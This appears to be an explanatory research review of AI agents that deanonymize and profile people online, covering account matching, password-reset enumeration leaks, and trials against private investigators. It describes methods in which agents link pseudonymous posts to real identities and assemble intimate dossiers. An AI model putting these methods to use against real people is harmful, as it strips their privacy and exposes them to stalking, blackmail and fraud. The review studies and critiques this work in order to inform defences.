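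A single post often reveals little. When Yu and colleagues showed GPT-4o 100 Reddit posts one at a time, it picked the correct one of five age bands for 41% of them and the correct gender for 76%. Models do much better with a long history of posts. AutoProfiler, the four-agent system from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, reads a user's posts in small batches and revises the profile after each batch. On a benchmark of invented users, AutoProfiler with GPT-4 identified the correct occupation 95.4% of the time, compared with 73.9% for Staab and co-authors' method. For location, the figures were 88.1% and 80.0%.

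The developers also ran AutoProfiler on 250 real Reddit users, who had written an average of about 860 posts and comments. It found an average of 86 attributes per user. Two researchers checked a sample of 1,000 attributes and agreed with every one that the system had rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence. However, they judged whether the posts supported the attributes, and had no independent record of who the users were.

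AutoProfiler's best-known result is that a model could name 85% to 92% of verified Twitter accounts from their inferred profiles. The share was 95% with GPT-5, which came out after the test data had been collected. Lermen and colleagues mistakenly cite the 85% to 92% figure as the accuracy of the inferred attributes, which was 82% to 91%. The named accounts all belonged to public figures, who are much easier to recognize from a profile than private individuals. The researchers also told the model that it was looking for a well-known person and let it use knowledge from its training.

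For ordinary Reddit users, the developers made the final link by hand. They chose the ten users with the most identifying profiles and compared the inferred attributes with LinkedIn profiles. This left fewer than five candidates for each user, and a single person for one of them. The developers left automated deanonymization out of the system, partly for ethical reasons.

### Naming people on the open web

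Other researchers have automated that last step. In December 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists, after removing some identifying details. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, selected 24 in which a scientist seemed to discuss a published work, and had an agent search the web for that work. The agent reported very high confidence in seven cases, and Li accepted six of them after checking by hand. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than $0.50.

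Some of the six works were theses, which identify the interviewee because they have one author. A paper with several authors only narrows the possibilities. Anthropic replied to Li that participants had consented to the public release of their transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

In February 2026, Lermen and colleagues reported a broader test. They needed accounts whose owners they already knew, so they selected 338 users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. A language model summarized each user's posts and removed names, web addresses, account handles and the titles of projects the user had founded, but left in facts such as employers, universities, hobbies and the names of colleagues. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person.

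The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 users, or 67%. It named the wrong person 25 times and gave no name for about a quarter of the users, so 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

Results were weaker on Reddit. The agent identified 13 of 25 people who posted about academic life, with 72% precision, but only 9 of 36 who had asked for advice on software careers, with 90% precision. Everyone in the second group had posted their own LinkedIn address, but once direct identifiers were removed, many of their posts contained only generic remarks about software work.

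Lermen and colleagues also returned to the interviews with scientists. They found 33 scientists who had discussed past research, and their agent proposed names for 11 of them. The researchers judged nine of the names correct and rejected two because the transcript contradicted the person's academic profile. Nine is more than Li's six, but both counts depend on human judgement because the interviews have no answer key.

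In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) used a small model to examine all 1,250 interviews and found 43 matches (3.4%) that held up after several rounds of checking. Most of the interviews were with the general workforce, and few ordinary jobs leave a public record as distinctive as a scientific paper.

To be able to check the models' answers, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves in a Reddit question-and-answer community. They removed names and other direct identifiers from the interviews and blocked search results from that community. The five best of the 15 model setups each identified between 47.0% and 48.3% of the people.

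The models' confidence ratings also helped separate correct names from wrong ones. In six of the setups with web search, only 18% to 45% of all proposed names were correct, but 89% to 97% of those marked as high confidence were. Someone searching in bulk could therefore discard the lower-confidence names without checking them.

### Matching accounts within a fixed pool

An open-web test depends on a commercial search engine that researchers can't inspect, so it is hard to know how much of the success is due to the model. Lermen and colleagues therefore built a second system, which looks for a match within a fixed collection of accounts. It has four stages:

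1. **Extract.** A language model reads each person's posts and condenses them into a short description of the facts that could identify them.
2. **Search.** Software converts each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and shortlists the candidates with the most similar numbers.
3. **Reason.** A language model compares the shortlisted candidates with the target and chooses one or none of them.
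4. **Calibrate.** The system estimates how likely each match is to be correct, so that its user can keep only the most reliable ones.

The second stage makes it practical to search large pools of accounts, because comparing lists of numbers takes far less computation than having a model read every pair. The fourth stage lets the user accept lower recall in exchange for higher precision. Since each stage resembles ordinary summarizing or ranking, the researchers doubt that model providers could reliably block this use.

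In the main test, the system received 987 LinkedIn profiles and had to find each person's account among about 89,000 on Hacker News. In a second test, the researchers split the comments of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later half, discarded a year in between, and asked the system to match the halves in a pool of 10,000. The table gives recall at two levels of precision.

| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit halves, 90% precision | Reddit halves, 99% precision |
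|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix Prize attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search only | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| All four stages | 54.2% | 45.1% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

Similarity search alone found many of the right accounts but did poorly at separating reliable matches from unreliable ones. Adding the later stages raised recall on Hacker News about tenfold at 99% precision.

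The first row understates the original Netflix attack, which does well when it has exact ratings and dates, as Ko and colleagues found. For the Hacker News test, the researchers had to reduce each person to a checklist of 332 attributes, such as programming languages, cities and employers. A checklist like that omits most of what makes someone recognizable in their writing.

The 45.1% figure is also uncertain. In their analysis of pool size, Lermen and colleagues report a recall of 33.0% for what appears to be the same pool, method and precision, and they don't explain the difference. At 90% precision the two analyses nearly agree, with recalls of 54.2% and 55.2%.

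### Larger pools and longer histories

More candidates mean more people who resemble the target. At 90% precision, the full system's recall fell from 68.3% with 1,000 candidates to 63.2% with 10,000 and 55.2% with 89,000. The researchers fitted a line to these and three other measurements:

Recall (%) = 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀(number of candidates)

Recall therefore falls by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the candidate pool. If that trend continued, recall would be about 45% with a million candidates and 27% with 100 million. No one has tested pools that large, and 100 million is more than a thousand times the size of the largest pool in the data.

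The amount a person has written matters more. In another Reddit test, the researchers compared what 9,781 users had said about films in a large general community with what they had said about them in five smaller ones. The system saw only their opinions on films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the users who had mentioned just one film in both places, 8.4% of those who had mentioned two to four, 23.2% of those who had mentioned five to nine, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

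For almost half of the users, the accounts had only one film in common, so overall recall was 8.5%. A few opinions about films were not enough to match most people's accounts. The minority who talked about films constantly were about as easy to match as the professionals on Hacker News, even though they hadn't mentioned a job or a town.

These systems rely mainly on what people write about. Authorship matching, also called stylometry, uses writing style, such as sentence structure and the use of small words like "of" and "but". Stylometry researchers usually try to exclude shared topics, which Lermen and colleagues treat as their main evidence. A well-known series of stylometry competitions used texts from around 100 authors.

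*De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests a method in which a language model compares texts in small groups, keeps the likeliest match from each group, and repeats the process with the remaining texts. On anonymized reviews, the method found texts by the same author among tens of thousands of candidates with accuracy "well above chance". Accuracy well above chance can still be low in a pool that large. With 20,000 candidates and one correct answer, a random guess is right 0.005% of the time, so a method 100 times better would still be wrong in 199 cases out of 200. Style could still help confirm a match that content had already suggested, and Lermen and colleagues propose combining the two.

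### When most targets have no match

The recall figures for the fixed pools apply only when every target has an account in the pool. Many targets in a real search won't have one, since most people with a LinkedIn profile have never posted on Hacker News. Any account a system names for those people is wrong.

Lermen and colleagues give a formula for the effect on precision:

Precision = (π × T) / (π × T + π × M + (1 − π) × F)

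Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. Among those targets, the true-match rate T (recall) is the share for whom the system names the right account, and the wrong-match rate M is the share for whom it names a wrong one. The false-alarm rate F is the share of targets without a match for whom it names any account.

Suppose a hypothetical system with T = 0.50, M = 0.03 and F = 0.02 is given 10,000 targets. If all of them have a match, it names 5,000 accounts correctly and 300 incorrectly, so its precision is about 94%. If only one in a hundred has a match, it names 50 accounts correctly and 3 incorrectly for those 100 people, and raises 198 false alarms among the other 9,900. Only 50 of its 251 answers are then right, so the same system's precision falls to about 20%.

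To get back to 90% precision, this system would have to cut its false-alarm rate from one in 50 to about one in 3,900. Its user could try accepting only the most confident matches, but the system would then miss more people.

Lermen and colleagues calculated that a version of their system without its strongest calibration method could find about 9% of matchable users at 90% precision, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match.

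That result goes further than the researchers' data can support. With matches so rare, 90% precision at 9% recall requires no more than about one false alarm per million unmatched targets. The researchers had 5,000 unmatched targets, too few to establish a rate that low. Even if none of them produced a false alarm, the true rate could, by the usual statistical rule, be as high as one in 1,700, and at that rate fewer than 2% of the named matches would be correct. If one target in ten has a match, however, precision stays above 90% even at that rate. The evidence is therefore good for searches in which matches are fairly common, such as looking for a forum's regular members among the staff of a company that many of them work for, but weak for searches of the whole internet.

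### People who keep their accounts apart

The main objection to these results is that the test subjects weren't hiding. The Hacker News users had published links to their LinkedIn profiles, and the people behind the AgentDoxx interviews had introduced themselves on Reddit. Removing the link afterwards doesn't change how openly they wrote. Someone who is happy to be found may mention an employer, a conference and a home town in the same week, which a more guarded writer would avoid.

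Researchers can't easily avoid this problem. Lermen and colleagues explain in a summary of their work that they didn't want to expose anyone who was actually anonymous, and that they couldn't have checked the answer if they had done so. They accept that their recall figures may be too high for the average user, and they make two arguments in reply.

First, they expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to other people even if recall does not. They see no reason why a well-calibrated system would make more mistakes about an average profile than about one of their test profiles, so they focus on results with very few false positives.

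This reply is only partly convincing, because precision also depends on the number of correct guesses. Suppose the invented system above correctly matches only 5% of a more guarded group and still names a wrong account for 3% of them. Even if everyone in the group has a match, its precision falls from 94% to about 63%. Its user could require more confidence before accepting a match, but wouldn't know how much more without a set of known matches for guarded people.

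Their second argument is that they split each Reddit user's single account in two, so those tests didn't depend on people who had linked their accounts. This avoids the original bias but introduces another, because each user wrote both halves under the same name and in the same place. A person with a secret account may use it to discuss things they never mention elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge this too, but argue that the method probably works more generally because it succeeded in several different kinds of test.

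In the AutoProfiler study, Reddit users who disclosed more sensitive facts tended to disclose fewer identifying ones, which suggests that people are more careful when they have more to lose. On the other hand, Yu and colleagues had more than 250 people use a simulated social network and then, with their permission, asked a model to infer their traits. The model was often accurate, even though many participants described themselves as protective of their data. However, the participants didn't know about the profiling while they were posting, and the model didn't try to name them.

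The interviews with scientists come closest to a real test, because the scientists had not linked themselves to their transcripts. But they had agreed to publication and had been warned not to share identifying information if they wanted to stay anonymous.

The results probably apply best to the many people who use a pseudonym out of habit and take no other precautions. Jacob Hoffman-Andrews of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, similarly says in CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* that people can be identified from small details posted where they don't imagine anyone is trying to unmask them. There is no comparable evidence about a whistleblower who invents a false home town and never mentions work.

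Another possible weakness is that models may remember some of these people from training. Lermen and colleagues respond that memory alone wouldn't explain why more reasoning raised recall on Hacker News from 36.0% to 45.1% at 99% precision. Wen and Li measured memory directly by switching off web search, and three of their models still named between 15% and 28% of the people. Memory therefore helps identify people with some public presence, but it would be little help in finding someone like Tom.

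Lermen and colleagues' results may also understate what current agents can do, because newer models have replaced the late-2025 ones they used. Wen and Li compared several generations of models on 143 interviews in which at least one model had already identified the person. GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, identified 42.0% of the people, while GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95.1%. Part of that gap reflects the size of the models. Two of the five best performers in the full test were models that anyone can download and run. In the trial that Paleka and colleagues published in December 2026, one volunteer said they hadn't expected an agent to connect them with a close relative, since neither of them had written publicly about the family link.

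Better reasoning may not help much if there is nothing to find. In Wen and Li's tests, models named the right person 91.2% of the time once that person had appeared in a search result, but even the best setup's searches returned the right person for only 53.3% of the interviews. An agent can't match a pseudonymous account to a name unless the owner or someone else has left similar details somewhere under that name.

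## What do password-reset pages reveal, and do agents use them?

Password-reset pages can expose unpublished links between a person's accounts. They may confirm that someone has an account on a site and show part of another email address or phone number that the person uses. On nearly every service researchers tested, at least one form revealed whether an account existed. No public study appears to show an LLM agent probing recovery pages, but the agent in the December 2026 trial searched data from past breaches, which can hold some of the same information.

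### A helpful answer to the wrong person

People often forget which email address they used to open an account, so many sites tell them when the address they enter has no account. But these sites give strangers the same information. If Tom's employer enters his address on a gambling site and gets the reply meant for existing customers, the employer learns that Tom once signed up and may gamble. Security researchers call this account enumeration.

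*Account Existence Leaks in Estonian Online Services*, a master's thesis at the University of Tartu (Eesmaa, 2025), traces such leaks to any observable difference between a site's responses to known and unknown email addresses. The same difference can occur on forms for signing in, registering or changing an email address. The message "Email already in use" keeps a customer from opening a second account, but it also reveals to anyone who enters the address that an account exists. Knowing that someone has an account on a dating or gambling site could be enough for blackmail, and accounts elsewhere may suggest a person's politics, finances or health.

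A site that offers to send a reset code to a second email address or phone number often shows part of that address or number as a hint, so that the account holder knows where to look. *Web password recovery* (2018) calls showing part of an alternative email address "a clear privacy breach" because a third party may be able to work out the rest.

Password-reset hints from several sites can reveal more together than any one does alone, an example of the mosaic effect. Sites decide separately which characters to hide, so one may show what another conceals, and each extra digit of a phone number cuts the remaining possibilities tenfold. The designers of each page may have judged their own hint safe without considering what other pages display.

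*Personal Information Leakage During Password Recovery of Internet Services* (Guri, Shemer and colleagues, 2016) examined the recovery process at six large services. Five showed the last two or three digits of a phone number, and several showed part of an email address. One also displayed groups of the account holder's friends, because it let friends vouch for a locked-out user. The study is ten years old, so it is weak evidence of what those services show today. It also didn't measure how often a stranger could recover a complete address or number.

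### How common the flaw is

In *Know their Customers*, Maceiras, Salehzadeh Niksirat and colleagues (2024) tested 63 services and found 93.7% vulnerable to account enumeration. They also surveyed 318 people, who were concerned about the privacy of their accounts. Participants were more susceptible to phishing emails that impersonated a service they used, so a list of someone's accounts is useful to a fraudster even if none of the accounts is embarrassing.

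Eesmaa tested 55 popular Estonian websites and apps, and all of them revealed whether an account existed in at least one way. These leaks were most common in registration and email-change forms, not password-reset pages, so a company that fixes only its reset page may still reveal who has an account.

How serious the flaw is depends partly on what the searcher wants. Someone building a marketing or phishing list needs to check millions of addresses, and at least 31 of the Estonian services seemed to lack even basic defences against automated checking. A stalker may want to know only whether one person uses one service, and Eesmaa points out that a slow manual check is enough for that.

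### Two large leaks and their repair

Messaging apps have a similar problem with phone numbers. When someone installs WhatsApp and shares their address book, the app shows which of their contacts already use it. This feature, called contact discovery, requires WhatsApp to reveal whether particular numbers have accounts.

Researchers had been warning about this for years. One group checked 10 million numbers in 2012, and another later took 34 days to check 50.5 million US numbers. In *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp*, Gegenhuber, Frenzel and colleagues (2025) generated 63 billion plausible mobile numbers for 245 countries and checked more than 100 million an hour, fast enough to repeat the 34-day study in about half an hour. They confirmed 3.5 billion WhatsApp accounts.

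For many of these accounts, the researchers could also collect a profile picture and a short "about" text, if the user had made them public. They could not read messages. But just having an account could be dangerous in countries that ban WhatsApp, and the researchers found active numbers in China and Myanmar. They sent all their queries from one university server without trying to disguise them, and WhatsApp didn't stop them. They deleted the data before publishing.

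The flaw took about 13 months to fix. The researchers first told Meta, which owns WhatsApp, about weak limits on queries in September 2024. In March 2025 they warned specifically about enumeration, and Meta marked the report as a duplicate. In April they reported that they had done it on a large scale. Meta closed that report as "not applicable", and the researchers reopened it. The two sides began working closely together only after the researchers sent Meta a paper with a publication date. By early October 2025, the researchers had confirmed that the countermeasures worked.

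WhatsApp now limits how many different accounts a user can look up over the lifetime of their own account. It also limits how many public profile pictures and "about" texts one user can retrieve. The company said that the researchers had compiled "basic public information" in a way that exceeded its intended limits, and that it had already been developing some of the defences. The limit on public pictures applies even when the owner has chosen to show a picture to everyone, so WhatsApp has in effect accepted that letting anyone see a picture is different from letting one person collect all of them.

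The other large leak was in Google's account recovery process. An independent security researcher known as brutecat found a way to get the phone number linked to almost any Google account, and 404 Media confirmed it with its own tests (*A Researcher Figured Out How to Reveal Any Phone Number*). According to Malwarebytes' *Google bug allowed phone number of almost any user to be discovered* (2025), the recovery page lacked Google's protection against automated requests, so software could try one possible number after another. The Hacker News (2025) reports that this took about 20 minutes in one case.

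The main danger was SIM swapping, in which a criminal gets a phone company to transfer the victim's number to a new SIM card and then receives the victim's reset codes. Brutecat reported the flaw on April 14, 2025. Google first considered exploitation unlikely but raised the severity to medium on May 22 (HotHardware, *Alarming Google Bug Exposes Account Phone Numbers Via Brute-Force Attack*). Google had removed the old recovery form by June 6, and it paid brutecat $5,000.

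### What fixes the problem

As a basic remedy, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes web security guidance, recommends responses that don't reveal whether an account exists. Eesmaa applies this to a reset page by having the site display the same message for every address before looking up the account, because even a small difference in response time can reveal whether the account exists.

Identical responses can confuse honest users. Auth0, which provides login software to other companies, acknowledges in *Password Reset Flow on New Universal Login* that people who enter an unregistered address may wait for an email that never comes. It suggests wording that makes clear an email will arrive only if there is an account. Eesmaa has a better solution, which is to email a reset link if the address has an account and a note explaining that it has none otherwise. Only the person who controls the inbox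 then learns whether the account exists.

This works only where the site can privately message the identifier's owner. Usernames can't receive messages, so a site that lets people choose one has to tell them when it is taken. Eesmaa also notes that one OWASP standard omits email-change forms from its requirement on this flaw, which may help explain why developers overlook them.

Rate limits, which cap the number of requests one user can make, are effective against mass collection but do little to protect Tom if his employer needs only one answer. They are also hard to set. WhatsApp can't put a low cap on all queries because ordinary users repeatedly look up the same contacts, so it counts how many different accounts a user looks up instead.

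A site can also show recovery hints only on devices where the account holder has logged in before. But someone who has just lost their phone is especially likely to need a hint and won't get one. The restriction also doesn't protect a person whose partner uses the same computer.

Finally, a site can notify the account holder. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers such notices for people logging in to government systems. NIST's *Change Log* lists revised rules for account recovery and user notices. When someone adds a new way of logging in, for example, NIST expects the provider to send a notice that explains what to do if something has gone wrong. That notice wouldn't alert the account holder to someone who reads a recovery hint and then leaves. A notice about every reset attempt would, but only after the site has revealed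 the hint.

Companies have been slow to adopt these measures. Eesmaa reported the flaws to the Estonian services and followed up with formal requests under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but only 15 of the 55 fixed the problem completely. Maceiras and colleagues reported their findings to national data protection authorities, which added recommendations to their guide for developers.

### Why this is active collection

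A recovery hint is arguably not open-source information, even though anyone can load the page, because the site offers it to the account holder and a stranger sees it only by starting a process meant for that person. Asking a site to reset Tom's password usually sends him an email, whereas reading his saucepan review doesn't involve him.

For that reason, it is not open-source work as the UN human rights office's manual defines the term. A journalist or human-rights investigator who follows the manual would therefore avoid these pages, even if the law allowed their use. Whether a reset request is unauthorized access under computer misuse law is a separate question.

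### What the agent studies report

The published agents, such as the one built by Chen and colleagues, mostly work from web pages, posts and images. Software for checking accounts existed before LLM agents and doesn't need a language model. *Social-HUMINT* (2026), which proposes a system for measuring how exposed people are on social media, describes existing tools that check many platforms for an identifier. Some produce many false positives, and others need constant updating as sites change their responses. An analyst then has to decide what the results mean. The proposed system uses a language model at this later stage to interpret and combine information, and leaves the final judgement to a person.

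The agent built by Paleka and colleagues had the widest reach. They say it used only sources that anyone can query online, but it did more than search the web. It sometimes guessed the addresses of unlisted parts of websites, and it inferred time zones from records of code changes. Guessing an address sends a request to somebody's server, so it is less passive than reading search results, but it doesn't involve anyone's account. Because the researchers withheld the agent's implementation, outsiders can't check every tool it had. The lack of any reported use of recovery pages is therefore weaker evidence than a published list of tools would be.

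The agent's use of breach data is better documented. Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать*, an article on the Russian security news site SecurityLab, reports that the agent consulted commercial databases, including services that search past leaks. It had no access to closed government or corporate systems, but because it used leak-search services, the trial's results don't show what an agent could find from deliberately published information alone.

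A stolen customer list, like a leaky reset page, can show whether an address had an account, though only as of the time of the theft. Looking someone up in the list is passive only in the sense that it involves no contact with the person or the site.

Such lists go out of date slowly. Gegenhuber and colleagues checked 488 million phone numbers from a Facebook leak that became public in 2021, and nearly half were still active on WhatsApp about six years after the data was collected. Google closed its recovery flaw in less than eight weeks, but companies cannot recall copies of a leaked database. Some of the active numbers may have passed to new owners, so an old record can point to the wrong person.

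## How do agents compare with human investigators in results, time and cost?

The best agent tested so far matched professional investigators on questions that can be answered from a desk, at about one-eighteenth of their cost, and beat them on those questions when it had a larger budget. That trial included only three investigators and seven subjects. In an earlier trial, an agent collected about six times as many facts as human analysts in roughly the same time but, unlike the analysts, got some of them wrong.

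### Three professionals and 88 questions

In a December 2026 trial, Paleka and colleagues compared their agent with three professional private investigators, whom they hired at an average of $72 an hour. The agent searched commercial databases and past leaks as well as the open web. According to Antipov, the agent and the investigators answered the same set of 88 questions about seven consenting volunteers. The questions were intrusive, covering family ties, romantic relationships, places of residence and other personal details.

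爱范儿 reports that the researchers fixed the questions in advance, so neither side could raise its score by collecting easy facts. The investigators could use their usual tools, paid databases and AI services. The trial therefore compared an agent working alone with professionals who could also use AI.

After about four hours on a case, the investigators had answered 55% of the questions correctly at an average cost of $284, nearly all of it for their time at $72 an hour. The agent reached 55% at a cost of $16 and 78% at an average cost of $70. It also answered 15 questions that none of the investigators could.

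Dividing $284 by $16 gives 17.75, which the researchers round to 18. That ratio compares the two sides at equal scores. At $70 the agent was only about four times cheaper, but it was also well ahead. The cost of each correct answer shows the difference more clearly:

| | Correct answers per volunteer | Cost per volunteer | Cost per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators | 6.9 | $284 | $41 |
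| Agent, smaller budget | 6.9 | $16 | $2.30 |
| Agent, larger budget | 9.8 | $70 | $7.10 |

The agent's later answers cost much more than its first ones. Going from 55% to 78% cost another $54 per volunteer and produced about three more answers, at roughly $19 each. That is still less than half the investigators' average cost per answer.

The 15 extra answers suggest that the agent did more than repeat the investigators' work at a lower price. But it scored 78%, leaving about 19 questions unanswered. If an investigator could answer some of those, a client who needed every answer would do best to use both the agent and an investigator.

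The sample is small. If the 88 answers were independent, a score of 55% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and a score of 78% about 9. Answers about the same person are not independent, because one undiscovered account or one common surname can make several of them wrong, so the true margins are wider. A gap of 23 points on the same questions is still hard to attribute to chance. The factor of 18 is less certain and would probably be different with seven other volunteers. The results also depend on who the three investigators were. If one of them had scored 30 points higher, their average would have risen by 10.

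The conditions favoured the agent. Antipov notes that the investigators couldn't interview witnesses, visit places or use some offline sources. They also had only about 19 minutes per question, and their score might have kept rising with more time, as the agent's did.

The time limit may explain some of the gap in scores, but it can't explain the gap in cost. The agent reached 55% for $16, which would pay an investigator for 13 minutes, and 78% for $70, which would pay for 58 minutes. The investigators needed four hours to reach 55%.

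The $16 covers the cost of running an existing agent, but not of building one. The researchers haven't released theirs, so anyone who wanted the same results would first have to build a comparable agent. That expense would matter a great deal to a person with one target but hardly at all to an organization with thousands.

### What volunteers made of their dossiers

In the larger part of the study, the agent wrote dossiers on about 140 volunteers, after an ethics review and with their informed consent. It started from each person's name and enough information to tell them apart from others with the same name. The average dossier contained 12,800 words and 12 photographs and cost about $100. Eighty-nine volunteers read theirs in full and completed a questionnaire.

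The volunteers rated the accuracy of the dossiers at 8.2 out of 10 on average, although nearly all found at least one error. The median volunteer was surprised by 11 findings. Paleka and colleagues say the agent occasionally recovered evidence of affairs, hidden relatives and home addresses. Twenty-seven percent of the volunteers rated the information's potential for harm as high.

According to Antipov's press account, about 80% of the volunteers found at least one fact that they thought was extremely hard to find. The other press account, from 爱范儿, describes the same result as the share who found at least one thing that shocked them. These descriptions aren't equivalent, because a home address could be shocking even if it took only one search to find.

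On either reading, the figure depends on what people expected to be public, and people often don't know what is. In a trial described below, three-quarters of the volunteers learned of information that had gone online without their consent. So a page can startle someone even if any competent investigator would have opened it in the first hour. The volunteers rated only dossiers written by the agent, so the study can't show whether a human investigator's dossiers would have startled them less.

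The volunteers who didn't finish the questionnaire could also affect these percentages. Some may have stopped reading their 12,800-word dossiers because they found them dull. Even if none of the missing volunteers had a startling finding or saw high potential for harm, the shares among all 140 would be about 51% and 17%, which are still large for searches that nobody had a particular reason to carry out. The true figures for harm could also be higher than the published ones, since people with a secret to protect have good reason not to volunteer.

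The volunteers' median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work. At $72 an hour, that would cost $2,160, about 22 times the agent's $100. Another 12% of the volunteers doubted that a specialist could compile such a detailed dossier at all.

The volunteers' figure of 30 hours is a guess, since most people have never commissioned an investigation, but the contest with the investigators provides a rough check. There, $16 of the agent's work matched about four hours of an investigator's, or $4 per human hour. At that rate, $100 of the agent's work would match 25 hours of an investigator's. Neither people nor agents progress at a steady rate, so the two estimates may be close partly by luck, but the result suggests that the volunteers' guess was at least reasonable.

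The comparison with $2,160 has a different weakness, because the figure estimates the cost of having a person write a dossier like the agent's. An investigator might deliver the most important findings for much less. Writing 12,800 words, about 25 single-spaced pages, would take up a good part of those 30 hours, and a client paying by the hour would probably ask for a few pages on what mattered.

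### Six times as many facts

Earlier studies compared automated research on people with human work, though on narrower tasks. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding et al., 2024) tested a tool that researched people online and then wrote phishing emails to them. The tool gathered accurate and useful information in 88% of cases and produced an inaccurate profile for 4% of participants. Recipients clicked the link in 54% of the fully automated emails, the same share as for emails written by human experts.

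The 88% measures whether a profile was good enough to support one convincing email. Knowing someone's job and current project may be enough for that, so the figure doesn't show how much the tool could find about a person.

Chen and colleagues asked for much more. In their first trial, the agent and a group of human analysts each tried to find as much as possible about the same 30 researchers. The researchers running the study checked each fact by hand. The agent's results depended on which language model it used:

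| Who searched | Facts per person | Share correct | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human analysts | 15.4 | 100% | 18 minutes |
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 95.9 | 93% | 21 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 100.7 | 79% | 14 minutes |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70.3 | 92% | 5 minutes |
| Agent with Qwen3 | 19.2 | 78% | 2 minutes |

With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 89 correct facts and seven wrong ones per person, for less than $3. If the analysts had charged the $72 an hour that Paleka and colleagues paid, their 18 minutes would have cost about $22. With the same model, 83% of the agent's photographs were authentic and showed the right person, compared with 40% of the analysts'.

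Chen and colleagues write that their agent is more than 90% accurate, finishes within 10 minutes and costs less than $3. But their cost estimate is for the version with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took longer than the analysts. The times below 10 minutes came from versions with other models. An agent may therefore be no faster than a human at investigating a single person. It saves time mainly on groups, because a user can run many copies at once, while one analyst spending 18 minutes on each of 1,000 people would need 300 hours.

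The analysts may also have been better searchers than their 15 facts suggest. They cited an average of 14.6 sources per person, while the agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro cited 12.8. But they recorded only about one fact per source, while the agent recorded more than seven. Some of the agent's lead therefore probably came from recording more details from each page. For example, an analyst may note only the employer from a researcher's home page, while the agent also lists degrees, prizes and former employers.

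A count of facts also gives a conference prize the same weight as a home address. The largest categories in this trial were accomplishments and online presence, and many of these facts came from academic and educational websites, as one would expect of researchers, who publish long lists of their achievements. The total therefore looks more invasive than many of the individual facts are. The questions that Paleka and colleagues set in advance are a better test of whether an agent can find what someone wants to know.

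The analysts spent only 18 minutes researching each person's whole life, about as long as the investigators in the later trial had for a single question. A stronger comparison would give agents and humans a fixed list of things to find and score each side against everything either side found. *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* used a version of this design for scholars' profile pages.

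The analysts did worse than the purpose-built agent, but in 18 minutes they could find more correct facts about a person than any ordinary AI assistant in the trial. None of those assistants found more than about nine correct facts per person, even in the "deep research" modes that search for longer before answering. Meta AI returned 18 facts per person in its deep research mode, more than the analysts did, but fewer than 1% were correct. Companies have since released much stronger models, so these results are weak evidence of what a chatbot would return today.

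### Volunteers from outside research

Chen and colleagues chose researchers for the first trial partly because researchers have plentiful public records that are easy to check, and they say the results may be an upper limit. The second trial used GPT-4.1 and a more varied group of 30 volunteers, but no human analysts. Each volunteer checked the findings about themselves.

The agent found about 68 facts in six minutes for each volunteer from outside research. The volunteers confirmed 92% as correct, compared with 79% for the researchers with the same model. The agent found 63 to 68 correct facts per volunteer, depending on whether the 68 includes the wrong ones, compared with about 80 per researcher. The volunteers were therefore somewhat less exposed, but the agent still found far more about each of them than the analysts had found about each researcher.

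The rise in accuracy is harder to explain. The volunteers could confirm facts about themselves that an outsider might have had to mark as unproven, or they may have been more lenient. The agent's sources were less reliable than its facts, since only 70% of its links worked and led to a page about the right person.

Of these volunteers, 75% found information published without their consent, and all of them said the information was beyond their control. Still, 80% supported the audit itself.

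The researchers also tested whether the profiles would help someone influence the same volunteers. For each volunteer, they prepared ten job suggestions, half based on the agent's profile and half on information from a weaker source. The volunteer picked the five most appealing without knowing which source each came from. The researchers did the same with products and titles for online posts.

The agent's suggestions made up 70% to 80% of the chosen items when the alternatives came from a model with web search and extra reasoning, and 90% to 97% when they came from a model without web search. The share would have been about half if the profiles had made no difference. A profile can therefore have commercial value even if it contains no secrets. The test didn't include suggestions based on a human analyst's notes, so it doesn't show whether the agent's longer list of facts made its suggestions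 more persuasive than those would have been.

### What changes when a search gets cheaper

Simple arithmetic shows how the price of a search affects who gets searched. Suppose a search costs c, has a probability p of finding something useful, and would be worth v if it did. It pays on average if:

p × v > c

If a useful discovery is worth $1,000, a $284 investigation pays only when the chance of making one is above 28%, so the searcher needs a reason to suspect the person. At $16, a 1.6% chance is enough, so it makes sense to search even people the searcher has no reason to suspect.

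Businesses with many customers or applicants could profit from even smaller discoveries. Chen and colleagues mention recruiters who screen candidates in bulk and shopping or social media platforms that add outside information to their users' profiles. A shop that valued a profile at $5 would not pay an analyst $22 to compile it, but it might use an agent for less than $3.

A government investigating many people could save even more. Investigating 100,000 people at the level of the 55% score would cost $28.4 million with human investigators and $1.6 million with the agent. A government could probably afford either, but human investigators would need 400,000 hours, or a year's work for about 200 people. The government would have to hire and train them, and any of them might object to the work or tell a journalist about it. Paleka and colleagues warn that, without legal limits, AI gives governments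 and others "unprecedented power over the speech and privacy of individuals".

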